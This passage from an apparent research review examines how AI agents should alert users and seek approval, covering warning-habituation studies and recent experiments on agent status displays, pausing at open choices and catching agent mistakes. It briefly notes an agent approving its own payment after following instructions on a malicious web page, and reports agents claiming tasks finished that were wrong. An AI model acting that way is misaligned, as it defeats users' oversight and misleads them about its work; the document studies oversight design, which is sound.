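The data also show signs of fatigue. The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56% of these warnings, and users continued past it 82% of the time. They continued past warnings about expired certificates, which made up 18%, only 57% of the time. They also continued past the most common error fastest, in a median of about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Fatigue may not be the whole explanation, since someone who visits the same misconfigured site every day already knows what the warning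 says.

Extra clicks did little to deter people. Chrome's warning about malicious software took two clicks to override and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users continued more often. Of those who reached the last step of Firefox's three-click certificate warning, 85% confirmed. An "Are you sure?" after an agent's payment request would probably add little protection, because people can click a second button without reading. Typing a publisher's name requires them to look at it.

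Almost nobody opened the explanations offered in browser warnings. Users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". An agent should therefore put details such as the price and date in the request itself, so users don't have to open anything to see them.

The figures come from people who agreed to share usage data, and the Firefox certificate data covers only about 11,000 warnings in test versions. The rates for Chrome's malware warning varied between 11% and 25% from week to week. Most people saw fairly few warnings. Chrome installations that showed any certificate warnings averaged 3.7 in about five weeks, though some users must have seen many more.

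### What repetition does

An agent that asks before each website, login and payment could easily produce more requests in a morning than these browsers produced warnings in a month. In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested the effect of heavy repetition by asking people to answer as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. "Yes" was the only answer available. Halfway through, a line of text that had shown only a count of the dialogs changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early.

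Only 14% of people shown a plain dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared. The yellow-on-black design, which had done well when people saw it once, did no better, at 15%. The rate was much higher, from about 44% to 74%, for designs that made people wait or act, and the one that made them type the text was again the most effective. The task was artificial, and people who found a design annoying had more reason to look for a way out. Even so, a colour that works at first may stop working by the time people have seen it twenty times.

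*Harder to Ignore*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups who saw few repetitions to measure the effect of repetition. With a plain dialog, more repetition cut by two-thirds the share of people who responded when the text changed. Repetition also weakened some of the designs that delayed people, but not the two that made people interact with the changed text.

In brain scans, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity in visual processing areas fell sharply as people saw the same warnings again. It also fell for pictures of ordinary software, but less. The researchers conclude that this habituation is a natural result of how the brain works, not a sign of laziness. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes a later study by the same group, in which activity dropped dramatically after only the second exposure.

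That later study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), also tested a remedy. A polymorphic warning changes its appearance each time, for example by adding a symbol, turning red or growing as it appears. Brain scans and mouse movements both indicated that people habituated less to these warnings.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people as they looked at warnings on five consecutive days. The participants' attention declined over the five days, recovering only partly overnight. Because scans measure attention rather than decisions, the researchers then studied three weeks of ordinary phone use.

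In the field experiment, 102 students chose, installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had built. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told students to reject any app whose permissions included charging purchases to their credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time or selling their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

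At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76%. In a statistical model of the results, each additional warning lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% if the warnings looked the same and 1.2% if they changed. Over 70 warnings, the odds fall by about 85% with unchanging warnings and 57% with changing ones.

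This study is probably the best evidence here on how people would treat an agent's requests over time. Students saw an average of only 4.7 warnings a day, about a third of them risky. If booking a train takes three requests, two such errands a day would produce more requests than that. It would also be rare for as many as a third of an agent's requests to be mistakes, so its users would have even less reason to keep checking.

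Changing the look slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes. Nothing bad happened to students who installed the risky apps, so some may have noticed the warnings but decided that they didn't matter, which a new background colour can't fix. Constantly redesigning an agent's requests also makes users easier to fool with a fake, because they never learn what a genuine request looks like.

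### Warnings during another task

Warnings can also fail because people are busy. Jenkins and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, scanned people's brains while security messages interrupted another task. The brain responded much less to a message when people were still occupied with the task, and larger reductions were associated with more disregard of the messages. When a message came immediately after the task, activity in an area important for memory was about the same as when there was no other task. In an online experiment, people disregarded a browser warning less often when it appeared at less demanding moments.

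Like the research on attention residue, this study suggests that an interruption can impair the user's answer. A payment request that covers the screen while the user is in the middle of a sentence might get a faster but worse answer than one that waits for the end of the paragraph. If the fare isn't about to expire, the agent should wait, however important the payment is.

### How long to remember an answer

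The simplest way to reduce repetition is to stop asking questions the user has already answered. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt tested how long Chrome should remember that a user had overridden a certificate warning. They randomly assigned users to one of six policies and recorded 1.6 million warnings over 28 days. The last column shows how often people who had overridden a warning heeded it when Chrome showed it again.

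| Chrome remembered for | Warnings heeded | Decisions later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One browser session | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Google chose one week because it wouldn't accept a rise in reversals of more than five points. The policy reached all users in September 2015, and people then heeded 72% of warnings. Chrome also deletes an earlier override if the site later shows a valid certificate.

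Weinberger and Felt hope that fewer unnecessary warnings will make people take the rest more seriously, but the table doesn't show that this happens. Much of the increase could come from how warnings are counted. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times despite the warning. That person heeds one warning in ten if the browser asks every time, but one in two if it remembers the first answer, even though their behavior is the same. An "Always allow" button in an agent likewise removes the easy approvals from the count, so a higher rate of refusals afterwards doesn't prove that people are reading more carefully.

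Remembering a choice for longer still saves interruptions, but the rise in reversals shows that some people may have been stuck for months with a choice they would have changed if Chrome had asked again. A permission that lapses after a week seems a sensible compromise for routine steps such as opening a familiar ticket site. It makes less sense for payments, because each payment is a new decision.

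Users may not know what they have agreed to. In surveys run a few months after the change, 49% of Australians and 60% of Americans said they didn't know how long Chrome would remember their answer. Just over half in each country wanted Chrome to remember it only while they were using the site, but then the warnings would repeat more often, and people tend to override repeated warnings. An agent should therefore list its standing permissions where the user can find and cancel them.

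### Prompts that other programs can't touch

Another argument for taking over the screen applies however carefully people read. A user can't make a safe decision if another program has faked the request, covered part of it or clicked the button.

When a program asks for permission to make changes to the whole computer, Windows by default dims the desktop and shows a single consent dialog that the user must answer before doing anything else. The dimmed desktop is a snapshot, and the dialog runs on a "secure desktop", a separate display environment that ordinary programs can't draw on or send clicks to. A malicious program therefore can't hide its own name in the dialog or press "Yes" for the user.

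A program can still draw a convincing copy of the dimmed screen, but clicking "Yes" on the copy grants no permission, since only Windows can do that. A copy that asks for a password is much more dangerous, because whoever made it can use the password later.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed that a web page can easily imitate a Windows dialog. Their installation dialog was part of a web page, but it copied Windows' translucent borders, moved when people dragged it and blinked when they clicked outside it. With the plain version, about three in five people agreed to install software from a game site they had never visited. Some participants suspected a fake, but excluding them did not noticeably change the results.

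The imitation's one weakness was that it couldn't extend beyond the browser page. This is a reason for a genuine prompt to cover areas a page can't reach, including the browser's address bar and the taskbar. The defence is incomplete because programs and some web pages can also fill the screen, and few users would think to check what a prompt covers.

Agents make the problem more serious because one that controls the whole desktop could approve its own request, either by mistake or by following instructions on a malicious web page. The approval button has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. The operating system or another trusted program should fill in the price and recipient from the actual transaction, since the agent's summary may repeat any mistake the agent made.

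The security argument is for a protected place to answer, and taking over the screen is only one way to provide it. Sending the request to the user's phone also puts it out of reach of an agent that controls only the laptop, and it leaves the report visible. Protection doesn't prevent habituation, however. The consent screen looks much the same every time, so people who install a lot of software can learn to click "Yes" as quickly as they would in any other dialog.

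### Chrome's quieter requests

People refuse most requests from websites to send notifications. Since February 2020, Chrome has replaced some of these requests with a small icon or a less prominent message that the user can ignore. It does this for people who repeatedly refuse and for sites whose requests most people turn down.

Bilogrevic and colleagues (2021), in *Shhh...be quiet!*, tested a quieter way of requesting permission to send notifications with more than 40 million users. It cut unnecessary actions, such as dismissing a request, by up to 30%. The rate at which people granted permission changed by less than 5%, so few people who wanted notifications seem to have missed the request.

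The quiet version works well because most people would have said no, and ignoring the request has the same result. It would suit an agent's offer to watch for cheaper fares next month, but not a request to pay £71, because the user probably wants the ticket and will lose it if they don't notice the request. Chrome's method of deciding which requests to quieten may be more useful to agent designers than the icon. Chrome uses people's past responses to similar requests. An agent could do the same, moving the offers its user always declines to the edge of the screen while still asking prominently about payments.

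## Experiments on where an agent shows its state and requests

The display of an agent that fills in records or spends money has to get the user's attention when something goes wrong, whereas Chrome's quiet permission requests don't. Researchers tested several such displays in 2025 and 2026, with ten to thirty people in each experiment. People's opinions of a display didn't always match how well they worked with it.

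### A window that changes colour

Chang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments to test Sidekick, the small window that turns from green to red as an agent's actions fail. Thirty people, with an average age of 22.6, played a teaching assistant with two jobs, solving two-digit sums and recording students' scores. They solved the sums in a browser while an agent copied the scores from a reference table into a spreadsheet behind the browser window. The spreadsheet had three columns of 16 cells, and the researchers had instructed the agent to enter two wrong scores in each.

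Each participant worked for eight sessions of eight minutes. They did both jobs by hand in the first and last sessions and had the agent's help in the other six, two with each display. In the chat condition, the agent described its progress in an ordinary chat window behind the browser. The peripheral-text condition added a small window in front of the browser with a short summary of what the agent was doing. Unlike this window, Sidekick's changed colour and showed a picture of the agent's screen.

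Sidekick also paused the agent and replayed its latest actions with spoken commentary when participants returned to the spreadsheet. While they stayed there, it read out the agent's reasoning, marked each click on the screen and played typing and clicking sounds.

People earned 3 points for a correct cell, lost 12 for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank one. They gained or lost 1 point on each sum. In pilot tests, people overlooked the agent's errors when the penalty was smaller and avoided the agent when the penalty was larger. The score didn't affect anyone's pay.

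| Average per session | Manual | Chat | Peripheral text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Spreadsheet errors | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches to the agent | – | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds per switch | – | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 64 | 53 | 56 | 54 |

Participants scored higher with Sidekick than alone or with peripheral text, and they had fewer spreadsheet errors with it than with peripheral text or chat. But Sidekick's 14-point lead in total score over chat, which was a plain window hidden behind the browser, was not significant at the usual .05 level (p = .079).

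People scored about ten points lower on average with peripheral text than with chat, and it was the only display that didn't clearly improve on their scores by hand. One participant said the unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Another couldn't do the sums and take in the text at the same time, which fits Weiser and Brown's doubts about putting symbols in the periphery.

Jin and colleagues cite SEEV, a model of visual attention that helps explain the result. In this model, where people look depends on how much something stands out (salience), how hard it is to look at (effort), how likely it is to show something new (expectancy) and how much it matters to the task (value). A line of text in a window that always looks the same doesn't stand out and takes effort to read. If the text also reassures people, the window may be worse than having no window.

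### Where the extra points came from

Under the scoring rules, correcting a wrong cell was worth 15 points, because it turned a loss of 12 into a gain of 3. People's spreadsheet scores were 19.5 points higher with Sidekick than with chat, and they had 1.2 fewer errors, which is worth roughly 18 points. Nearly all of Sidekick's advantage on the spreadsheet therefore came from people catching about one more error per session.

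By the same arithmetic, people got about 38 of the 48 cells right with Sidekick, 36 with chat and 32 with peripheral text. They seem to have done badly with peripheral text mainly because they left more cells blank, which may be because they were slow to notice when the agent was stuck.

Sidekick's advantage also depends on the penalty for mistakes, so a display like this is most useful when mistakes have serious consequences. If a wrong cell had lost 3 points instead of 12 and everyone had behaved the same way, Sidekick would have led chat by about 3.5 points in total score.

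Chang and colleagues found no significant difference in the arithmetic scores and concluded that Sidekick didn't disrupt people's main task. That claim is stronger than the data support. Subtracting the spreadsheet scores from the totals leaves about 64 points for arithmetic with Sidekick, 69 with chat and 70 with peripheral text. A gap of five or six points could be chance in an experiment of this size, but the busier display could also have caused it. One participant said, "Too many things going on split my attention", and would have preferred the plain chat with a colour cue on demand.

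People with the window still checked on the agent. They switched to it about once every 40 seconds whichever display they had, and how often and how long they looked didn't differ significantly between displays. One participant said that "monitoring becomes an extra task". Sidekick seems to have helped people get more out of each look. People reported a lower workload with all three displays than when working by hand, but no display reduced it more than the others.

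People's opinions of Sidekick were better than its results. They rated it more helpful than either of the other displays for multitasking and for noticing errors in time to step in. But they didn't trust it more, find it easier to use, or feel more confident of finishing both jobs accurately.

### Which feature helped

Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick's features together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the coloured window. In interviews, 21 participants credited the colours, 19 the short summaries and 12 the pictures of the agent's screen. But the window changed colour only after several failed actions in a row, so two wrong scores in a column might not have triggered a change. The replay may have done more than the colours to reveal those errors. The automatic pause when the window turned red could also have prevented errors, even if nobody was looking.

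A version with only the changing colour would be a useful comparison, because it is closest to the badges and status bars in current products. These can show that an agent has stopped, but few users who click on the icon will get a narrated replay.

The conditions suited a peripheral display in other ways. Participants doing two-digit sums reached a breakpoint every few seconds, when they submitted an answer, and could glance at the agent without losing much, whereas someone writing a report has far fewer such moments. The researchers also made the agent get one cell in eight wrong, so participants had good reason to keep checking it. Today's agents fail less often, and a window that has been green for a week is easy to forget. Each person used each display for only 16 minutes, which is too short for much habituation.

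None of the displays interrupted the participant. Even when Sidekick paused the agent, the sums stayed on the screen and the participant could finish one before responding. A full-screen message at that point might have brought help sooner, or it might have lost the participant more sums than it saved cells. The experiment therefore gives no evidence for or against takeovers. This gap matters because the calculations of when to ask favoured takeovers when mistakes are serious, which is also when Sidekick did best.

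### Showing part of an app

A phone has little room for a permanent window, so designers also have to decide how much to show when the agent needs an answer. AgentLens, a prototype by Kim and colleagues (2026), works on a virtual display and places an overlay on the screen only when it needs the user. According to Jin and colleagues, it then chooses among a full, a partial and a generated interface.

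In the train example, a full interface could be the ticket app's results page. A partial one could be just the two rows with the 8:15 and the 9:45. A generated one could be a new card, not part of the ticket app, with a button for each train. The full page gives the user the best chance of noticing if the agent searched for the wrong day. The card is probably the quickest to read, but it contains only what the agent selected as relevant.

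Kim and colleagues used early formative studies to shape the design of AgentLens, then compared it with alternatives in a study with 21 people. Eighteen of them (85.7%) preferred AgentLens, and it scored 1.94 for usability on a scale where lower is better. This is good evidence that people like an agent that works out of sight and adapts what it shows. Neither figure measures whether participants answered faster, made better choices or missed fewer requests.

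A full interface on a phone leaves little room for anything else, so AgentLens may itself briefly take over the screen. The result therefore isn't evidence against takeovers either. People may have liked that the agent left the screen alone until it had something to ask.

### Preferred but slower

In one experiment, people preferred the less obtrusive design even though it took them longer. *Sensible Agent* (2025) describes an assistant for augmented-reality headsets, which add images and sound to what the wearer sees and hears. It detects what the wearer is doing and offers help in one of three forms: a small icon at the edge of the view, a yes-or-no question, or a choice of three actions. Depending on the situation, the wearer can reply with a nod, hand sign, hum, word or steady look, so someone whose hands are full might nod.

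Ten people from the researchers' own organisation tried it in scenes such as reading a menu, cooking and commuting. They also tried an assistant that waited for them to ask for help aloud.

| Average result | Unobtrusive offers | Spoken requests |
|---|---|---|
| Preference (1–7) | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 21 | 65 |
| Time per interaction | 28.5 seconds | 16.4 seconds |

The researchers expected the offers to take longer, because the wearer has to consider a suggestion before getting any help, while a spoken request gets an answer directly. Timing began only after participants signalled that they were ready, so it may have missed time they spent working out what to ask. Still, an unobtrusive request isn't necessarily brief. Participants spent some of the 28.5 seconds waiting for the assistant's reply, but the interaction lasted far longer than the interruptions that made people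 lose their place in Altmann's experiments.

The lower mental demand may have come mostly from the assistant starting the conversation, rather than from how its offers looked. In the other condition, participants had to start it themselves. One participant said, "I didn't even have to think to ask." An agent that takes over the screen with a clear question would save its user the same effort. The two assistants' scores on a standard usability questionnaire did not differ significantly.

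With subtle replies, looking at an option for 3.5 seconds selected it. Five participants said that this sometimes conflicted with reading the panel, so they looked away to avoid choosing by accident. This might be acceptable for asking whether someone wants to hear more about a painting, but it would be a bad way to approve a payment, because the people who read the request most carefully would be the most likely to approve it by mistake. One participant also needed three seconds to work out what an icon meant.

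Before building the assistant, the researchers asked 40 people what kind of offer they would want in imagined scenes. People preferred a choice of three options 42% of the time, a yes-or-no question 36% of the time and an icon 22% of the time. The share choosing icons rose to 40% in social situations, and the share choosing yes-or-no questions rose to 48% when people were in a hurry. People most often wanted the offer presented with sound and pictures together (38%), but tended to choose pictures alone in quiet or crowded places.

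People rarely kept to one form across the versions of an activity, such as shopping alone, in a rush or in an unfamiliar shop. Someone chose the same form in at least 80% of the versions in only 23 cases. The paper gives the total as 240 cases, but each person saw only three of the six activities, so it was probably 120. Even with the lower total, most people's choices varied with the situation, which makes a single setting such as "always notify me quietly" less attractive than it sounds. However, participants were choosing for imagined scenes and might settle into a habit with a real device.

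### Making the agent's activity visible

Showing users where an agent is working can also make it less disruptive, because its actions are less likely to surprise them. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) tested this with 18 computer science students, who wrote small Python programs with three versions of an assistant based on GPT-4.

The first version answered only when the student asked. The second also acted by itself, sending messages or changing the code when, for example, the student ran the program or stopped typing for 30 seconds. The third behaved like the second but had its own cursor, with a bubble that showed what it was doing, such as "Writing code...". It also attached its conversations to the relevant lines of code.

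| Average rating (1–7) | Answers only when asked | Acts by itself | Acts by itself, visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt disruptive | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Student aware of its actions | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

Students found both assistants that acted on their own much more disruptive than the one that waited. The visible one seemed a little less disruptive than the hidden one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the paper's claim that the cues reduced disruption is based mainly on interviews. Several students said the cursor helped them follow what the agent was doing, while others found it distracting or thought it took up too much space. As with Sidekick, the researchers changed several things at once, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown whether the cursor or the attached conversations caused it.

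As in Mark's experiment with interrupted emails, the disruption didn't slow people down. Students finished the tasks in just under 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between the versions. They spent less time making sense of each reply from the assistants that acted by themselves, 19 or 20 seconds compared with 34.5. The researchers think this may be because the help came when it was relevant.

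The records of each intervention are more informative than the average ratings. Of the assistants' 398 interventions, students used or answered 53%, ignored or missed 35% and found 12% disruptive. They responded to two-thirds of the interventions that came after a program run. Interventions when students stopped typing worked poorly, because those students were often thinking hard.

The students were working on the same code as the agent, so they needed to know where it was working, and a visible cursor showed them. The cursor would be less useful to someone writing a report while an agent books a train on a virtual display. For that person, the experiment's main lesson is that an agent that acts without being asked can feel intrusive even when all its actions are visible.

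### Waits of a minute or two

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied waits while an agent works that are too short for other serious work but too long to spend watching a progress message. They first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day.

Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent, mostly to catch mistakes, although some couldn't follow what it was doing. Eleven said they sometimes switched to other work, and seven said they sometimes turned to their phones or social media. They rarely knew how long a task would take. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". This participant often missed the end of a run even while watching for it.

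The researchers then built Sidecar, a side chat that sits next to the agent's chat and has access to everything the agent is doing. Users can ask it questions and draft their next instruction without disturbing the agent. It also lists decisions the agent made on its own and ideas the user might want to explore. For someone building a website to plan a shared meal, it might list the formula the agent chose to calculate how much food to make.

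In an early version, cards appeared during a wait and vanished afterwards. The researchers found this too distracting, so they kept the panel on the screen and changed only the small text inside it. They also held back new suggestions while the user was typing to the agent.

Sixteen people from a large technology company tested the final version. Half made short videos with an agent and half built web tools. Everyone did one task with the side chat and one without, working for about 15 minutes on each. The researchers told them to spend the waits as they normally would. The typical wait was a little over a minute in both conditions.

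| | Without the side chat | With the side chat |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention felt fragmented (1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt they made progress while waiting (1–7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The side chat clearly changed where people spent their time. The 13% probably understates how often their attention was elsewhere, because the logs didn't record people picking up a phone with the agent still on the screen, as one participant did. Median ratings show that people felt more focused but found the task more demanding. Part of the extra effort was useful thinking about the task, but people also had to work out how suggestions related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions that arrived too quickly or dealt with things too far ahead were the most tiring.

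Pu and colleagues collected surveys, logs and interviews, but didn't measure whether the videos or websites were better. Six participants said the side chat helped them spot an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, which could plausibly improve the results. Participants' feeling of being productive is weaker evidence of better results, particularly because five people mentioned the tool's novelty.

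Keeping people on the agent's page is also an odd measure of success for a background agent. A designer refining a video with an agent may be better off staying with it. But the user with a report due this afternoon handed over the train booking so they could leave, and a side chat full of ideas about the journey would be another interruption. The most relevant finding for that user is that when people left without any support, six participants described having to keep returning to check whether the agent had stalled or needed their input, with one saying, "your vigilance is everywhere."

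An agent could help by telling people how long they have, if it could predict the length of each wait. Pu and colleagues tried to do this with a language model, using the user's instruction and the first signs of activity, but the predictions weren't accurate enough to use and tended to be too long. A countdown that is often wrong would give people another thing to check. For now, an agent can more safely promise to tell the user when it has finished or needs an answer, and it must do so in a way that reaches someone who has stopped watching.

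## Experiments on when an agent pauses and what it shows

In Kahlon's tests, models often failed to detect that they needed the user. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser agent for blind and low-vision people that looks for open choices as it works and pauses when it finds one.

In an initial field study, four blind or low-vision people spent a week giving everyday web tasks to an ordinary agent. Of 576 feasible tasks, the agent reported finishing 484 but completed only 189 correctly. In another 182, the instructions were incomplete or ambiguous. Sometimes the user had left out a detail, such as a travel date, and the agent kept whatever the website had filled in. Sometimes several options fitted, as when several flavours of sparkling water shared the lowest price, and the agent picked one. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the tasks with the participants, they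 found that in 95% of these situations the participants had not realised there was a choice. Sighted users are in much the same position when their agent works in a hidden browser.

### Pausing at an open choice

Morae goes through the same routine at each step of a task:

1. It plans its next actions and first carries out any that would reveal the options, such as sorting a page by price.
2. It asks itself whether anything is unclear, for example whether several items match the request or the user has left out a detail.
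3. If something important is unclear, it checks whether it knows enough to describe the options, and gathers more details if it doesn't.
4. It then pauses and shows a short form with the options. If nothing important is unclear, it carries on.

An agent can ask about a missing goal at the start, but it finds some choices only after it has begun the task. If two trains on Thursday morning both cost £48, for example, Morae would have to find both and look up their arrival times before it could ask a useful question. In the researchers' test tasks, the right moment to pause came on average at about the fourth of five or six steps.

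Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. They compared it with OpenAI's Operator and with a simpler agent given only three examples and an instruction to pause when the user's preferences were unclear.

| Tasks handled correctly | Simple instruction | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause needed | 18.0% | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| No pause needed | 33.1% | 55.5% | 44.8% |
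| All tasks | 25.5% | 53.1% | 55.2% |

Morae was better at pausing and worse at tasks that needed no pause. Its small overall lead depends on the even mix of the two kinds of task. On these figures, Operator would do better overall if fewer than about 42% of tasks needed a pause, and in the field study only about 32% did. Morae might still be the better choice for shopping, where a needless question usually does less harm than a wrong purchase. All these agents are from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates themselves are a poor guide to how current agents perform.

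Ten other blind or low-vision people then used three agents to shop, edit a calendar and change a document. One of the agents, the basic one, was the open-source program that Morae extends.

| Average result | Basic agent | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time (seconds) | 56 | 87 | 129 |
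| Awareness of results (1–7) | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though they took about 50% longer with it than with Operator. If the times are averages per attempt, the time per successful task, counting failed attempts, was nearly the same: about 3.5 minutes with Morae and 3.3 with Operator. But participants had no other work for the pauses to interrupt. Morae also differed from the other agents in its forms and sounds, and the experiment can't separate their effects from those of the pauses.

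### Requests for people who can't see the screen

Operator showed its work by streaming pictures from a remote browser. Many blind people use screen readers, which turn the text and controls on a screen into speech or braille. Participants found it hard to check Operator's work because their screen readers had no direct access to the remote page.

Someone who relies on a screen reader will similarly miss a silent visual overlay, such as a window turning from green to red or a yellow badge on the taskbar, unless the software also provides a sound, a vibration or text that the screen reader announces. Leaving the cursor where it is helps a sighted writer but can make the request harder for a screen reader user to find, because a screen reader normally follows the user's position on the page. Developers can mark a message so that the screen reader announces it without moving the cursor.

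Morae plays different sounds when it clicks, types, finishes an action or needs an answer. One participant said they could tell from the sounds when a calendar change had worked, but often weren't sure with Operator. Others wanted to adjust the sounds or add vibration.

Speech is harder to ignore than a label at the edge of the screen. A spoken sentence about train fares would compete with the report that a blind writer is listening to. A short tone, with the question available on request, is probably the closest equivalent to a quiet notification. It also lets the user control the timing, which helped players in McFarlane's experiment.

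### Supervising from a plan

The user could also make more decisions before the agent starts. For example, they could approve a plan to choose the cheapest train on Thursday morning and spend no more than £60, instead of approving every click.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four strategies for supervising an agent in a study with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided work between the user and the agent and in how closely they involved the user. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's success at stopping such actions once they were visible didn't improve as much. Participants didn't rate any one strategy best on every measure.

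Chen and colleagues also found that the right controls weren't enough, because whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment called for their judgment. For example, someone who sees the agent open a payment page and takes it for another routine step has little reason to press "Stop".

Approving a plan may also make people less watchful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But a plan can't cover everything that might happen. If the user has approved spending up to £60 and the fare rises to £71, the agent should ask again and make the departure from the plan obvious.

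### Finding the agent's mistake

More frequent pauses, like the checkpoints Zhou and colleagues tested, prevent mistakes only if people recognise a mistake when they see one. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this problem with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

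In the first of three studies, 12 people ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed.

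The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of requirements and assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. These figures are rough because each summary came with different tasks. But people's explanations suggest that showing the agent's process can mislead them, as several accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed reasonable.

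For the third study, the researchers improved the list and connected it to the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The agent's assumptions appeared below the requirements. In the train example, "leaves on Thursday" would be a requirement and "no railcard" an assumption. Clicking an entry took the user to the relevant text and screenshot.

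Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. They used the new interface for four answers and the ordinary record for the other four.

| Result | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

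Based on counts derived from the paper's averages, the new interface didn't help people catch more wrong answers. The four-point gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary record. People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, which is worrying because a confident user is less likely to look again. With only 12 participants, the time saving could be due to chance.

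The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong about having met it. A tick beside "leaves on Thursday" would then make the agent's mistake more convincing. Showing the date from the ticket page would be safer because the user could compare it with the instruction. Replaying the agent's latest steps, as Sidekick does when the user returns, could also reveal the mistake, but people may still approve a wrong result because the steps look sensible.

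The assumptions seem more useful than the ticks, because they show decisions the user might have made differently. Participants in the second study praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found. An agent that tells the user "I couldn't find the child's price, so I estimated it" makes the weak point of its answer much easier to spot.

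### Checks that miss the problem

People can also actively check an agent's work and still miss what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to produce six short functions with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a fault that the tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

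Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check it.

| How far participants got | Hidden faults |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required tests | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
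| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without such a targeted check, and at least one of them did so by reading the code.

A test can reveal a fault only if the fault changes the test's result. In one case, an agent wrote a function that was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning an example without a refund would give the right total every time. A better check would be to enter a £20 charge and a £20 refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

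Asking the agent to check its own work often had the same weakness. Some participants told it to "check" the code without saying what to look for. Others had it write tests and then ran them. This can work if the user understands what the tests cover. But if the agent has misunderstood the rule about refunds, its tests may repeat the mistake. Likewise, an agent that has misread Thursday as Friday may reply that the booking is correct.

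Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions performed. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second half, but they targeted their checks better and were better at recognising what the results meant. This suggests that a request should direct the user to the fact most worth checking, because a general warning to "review carefully" may only lead to more of the wrong checks.

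A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but a single success afterwards may have been enough to make them relax. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it could easily be misleading.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Four of the six tasks contained a fault, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most people who use an agent today.

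### What an approval screen shows

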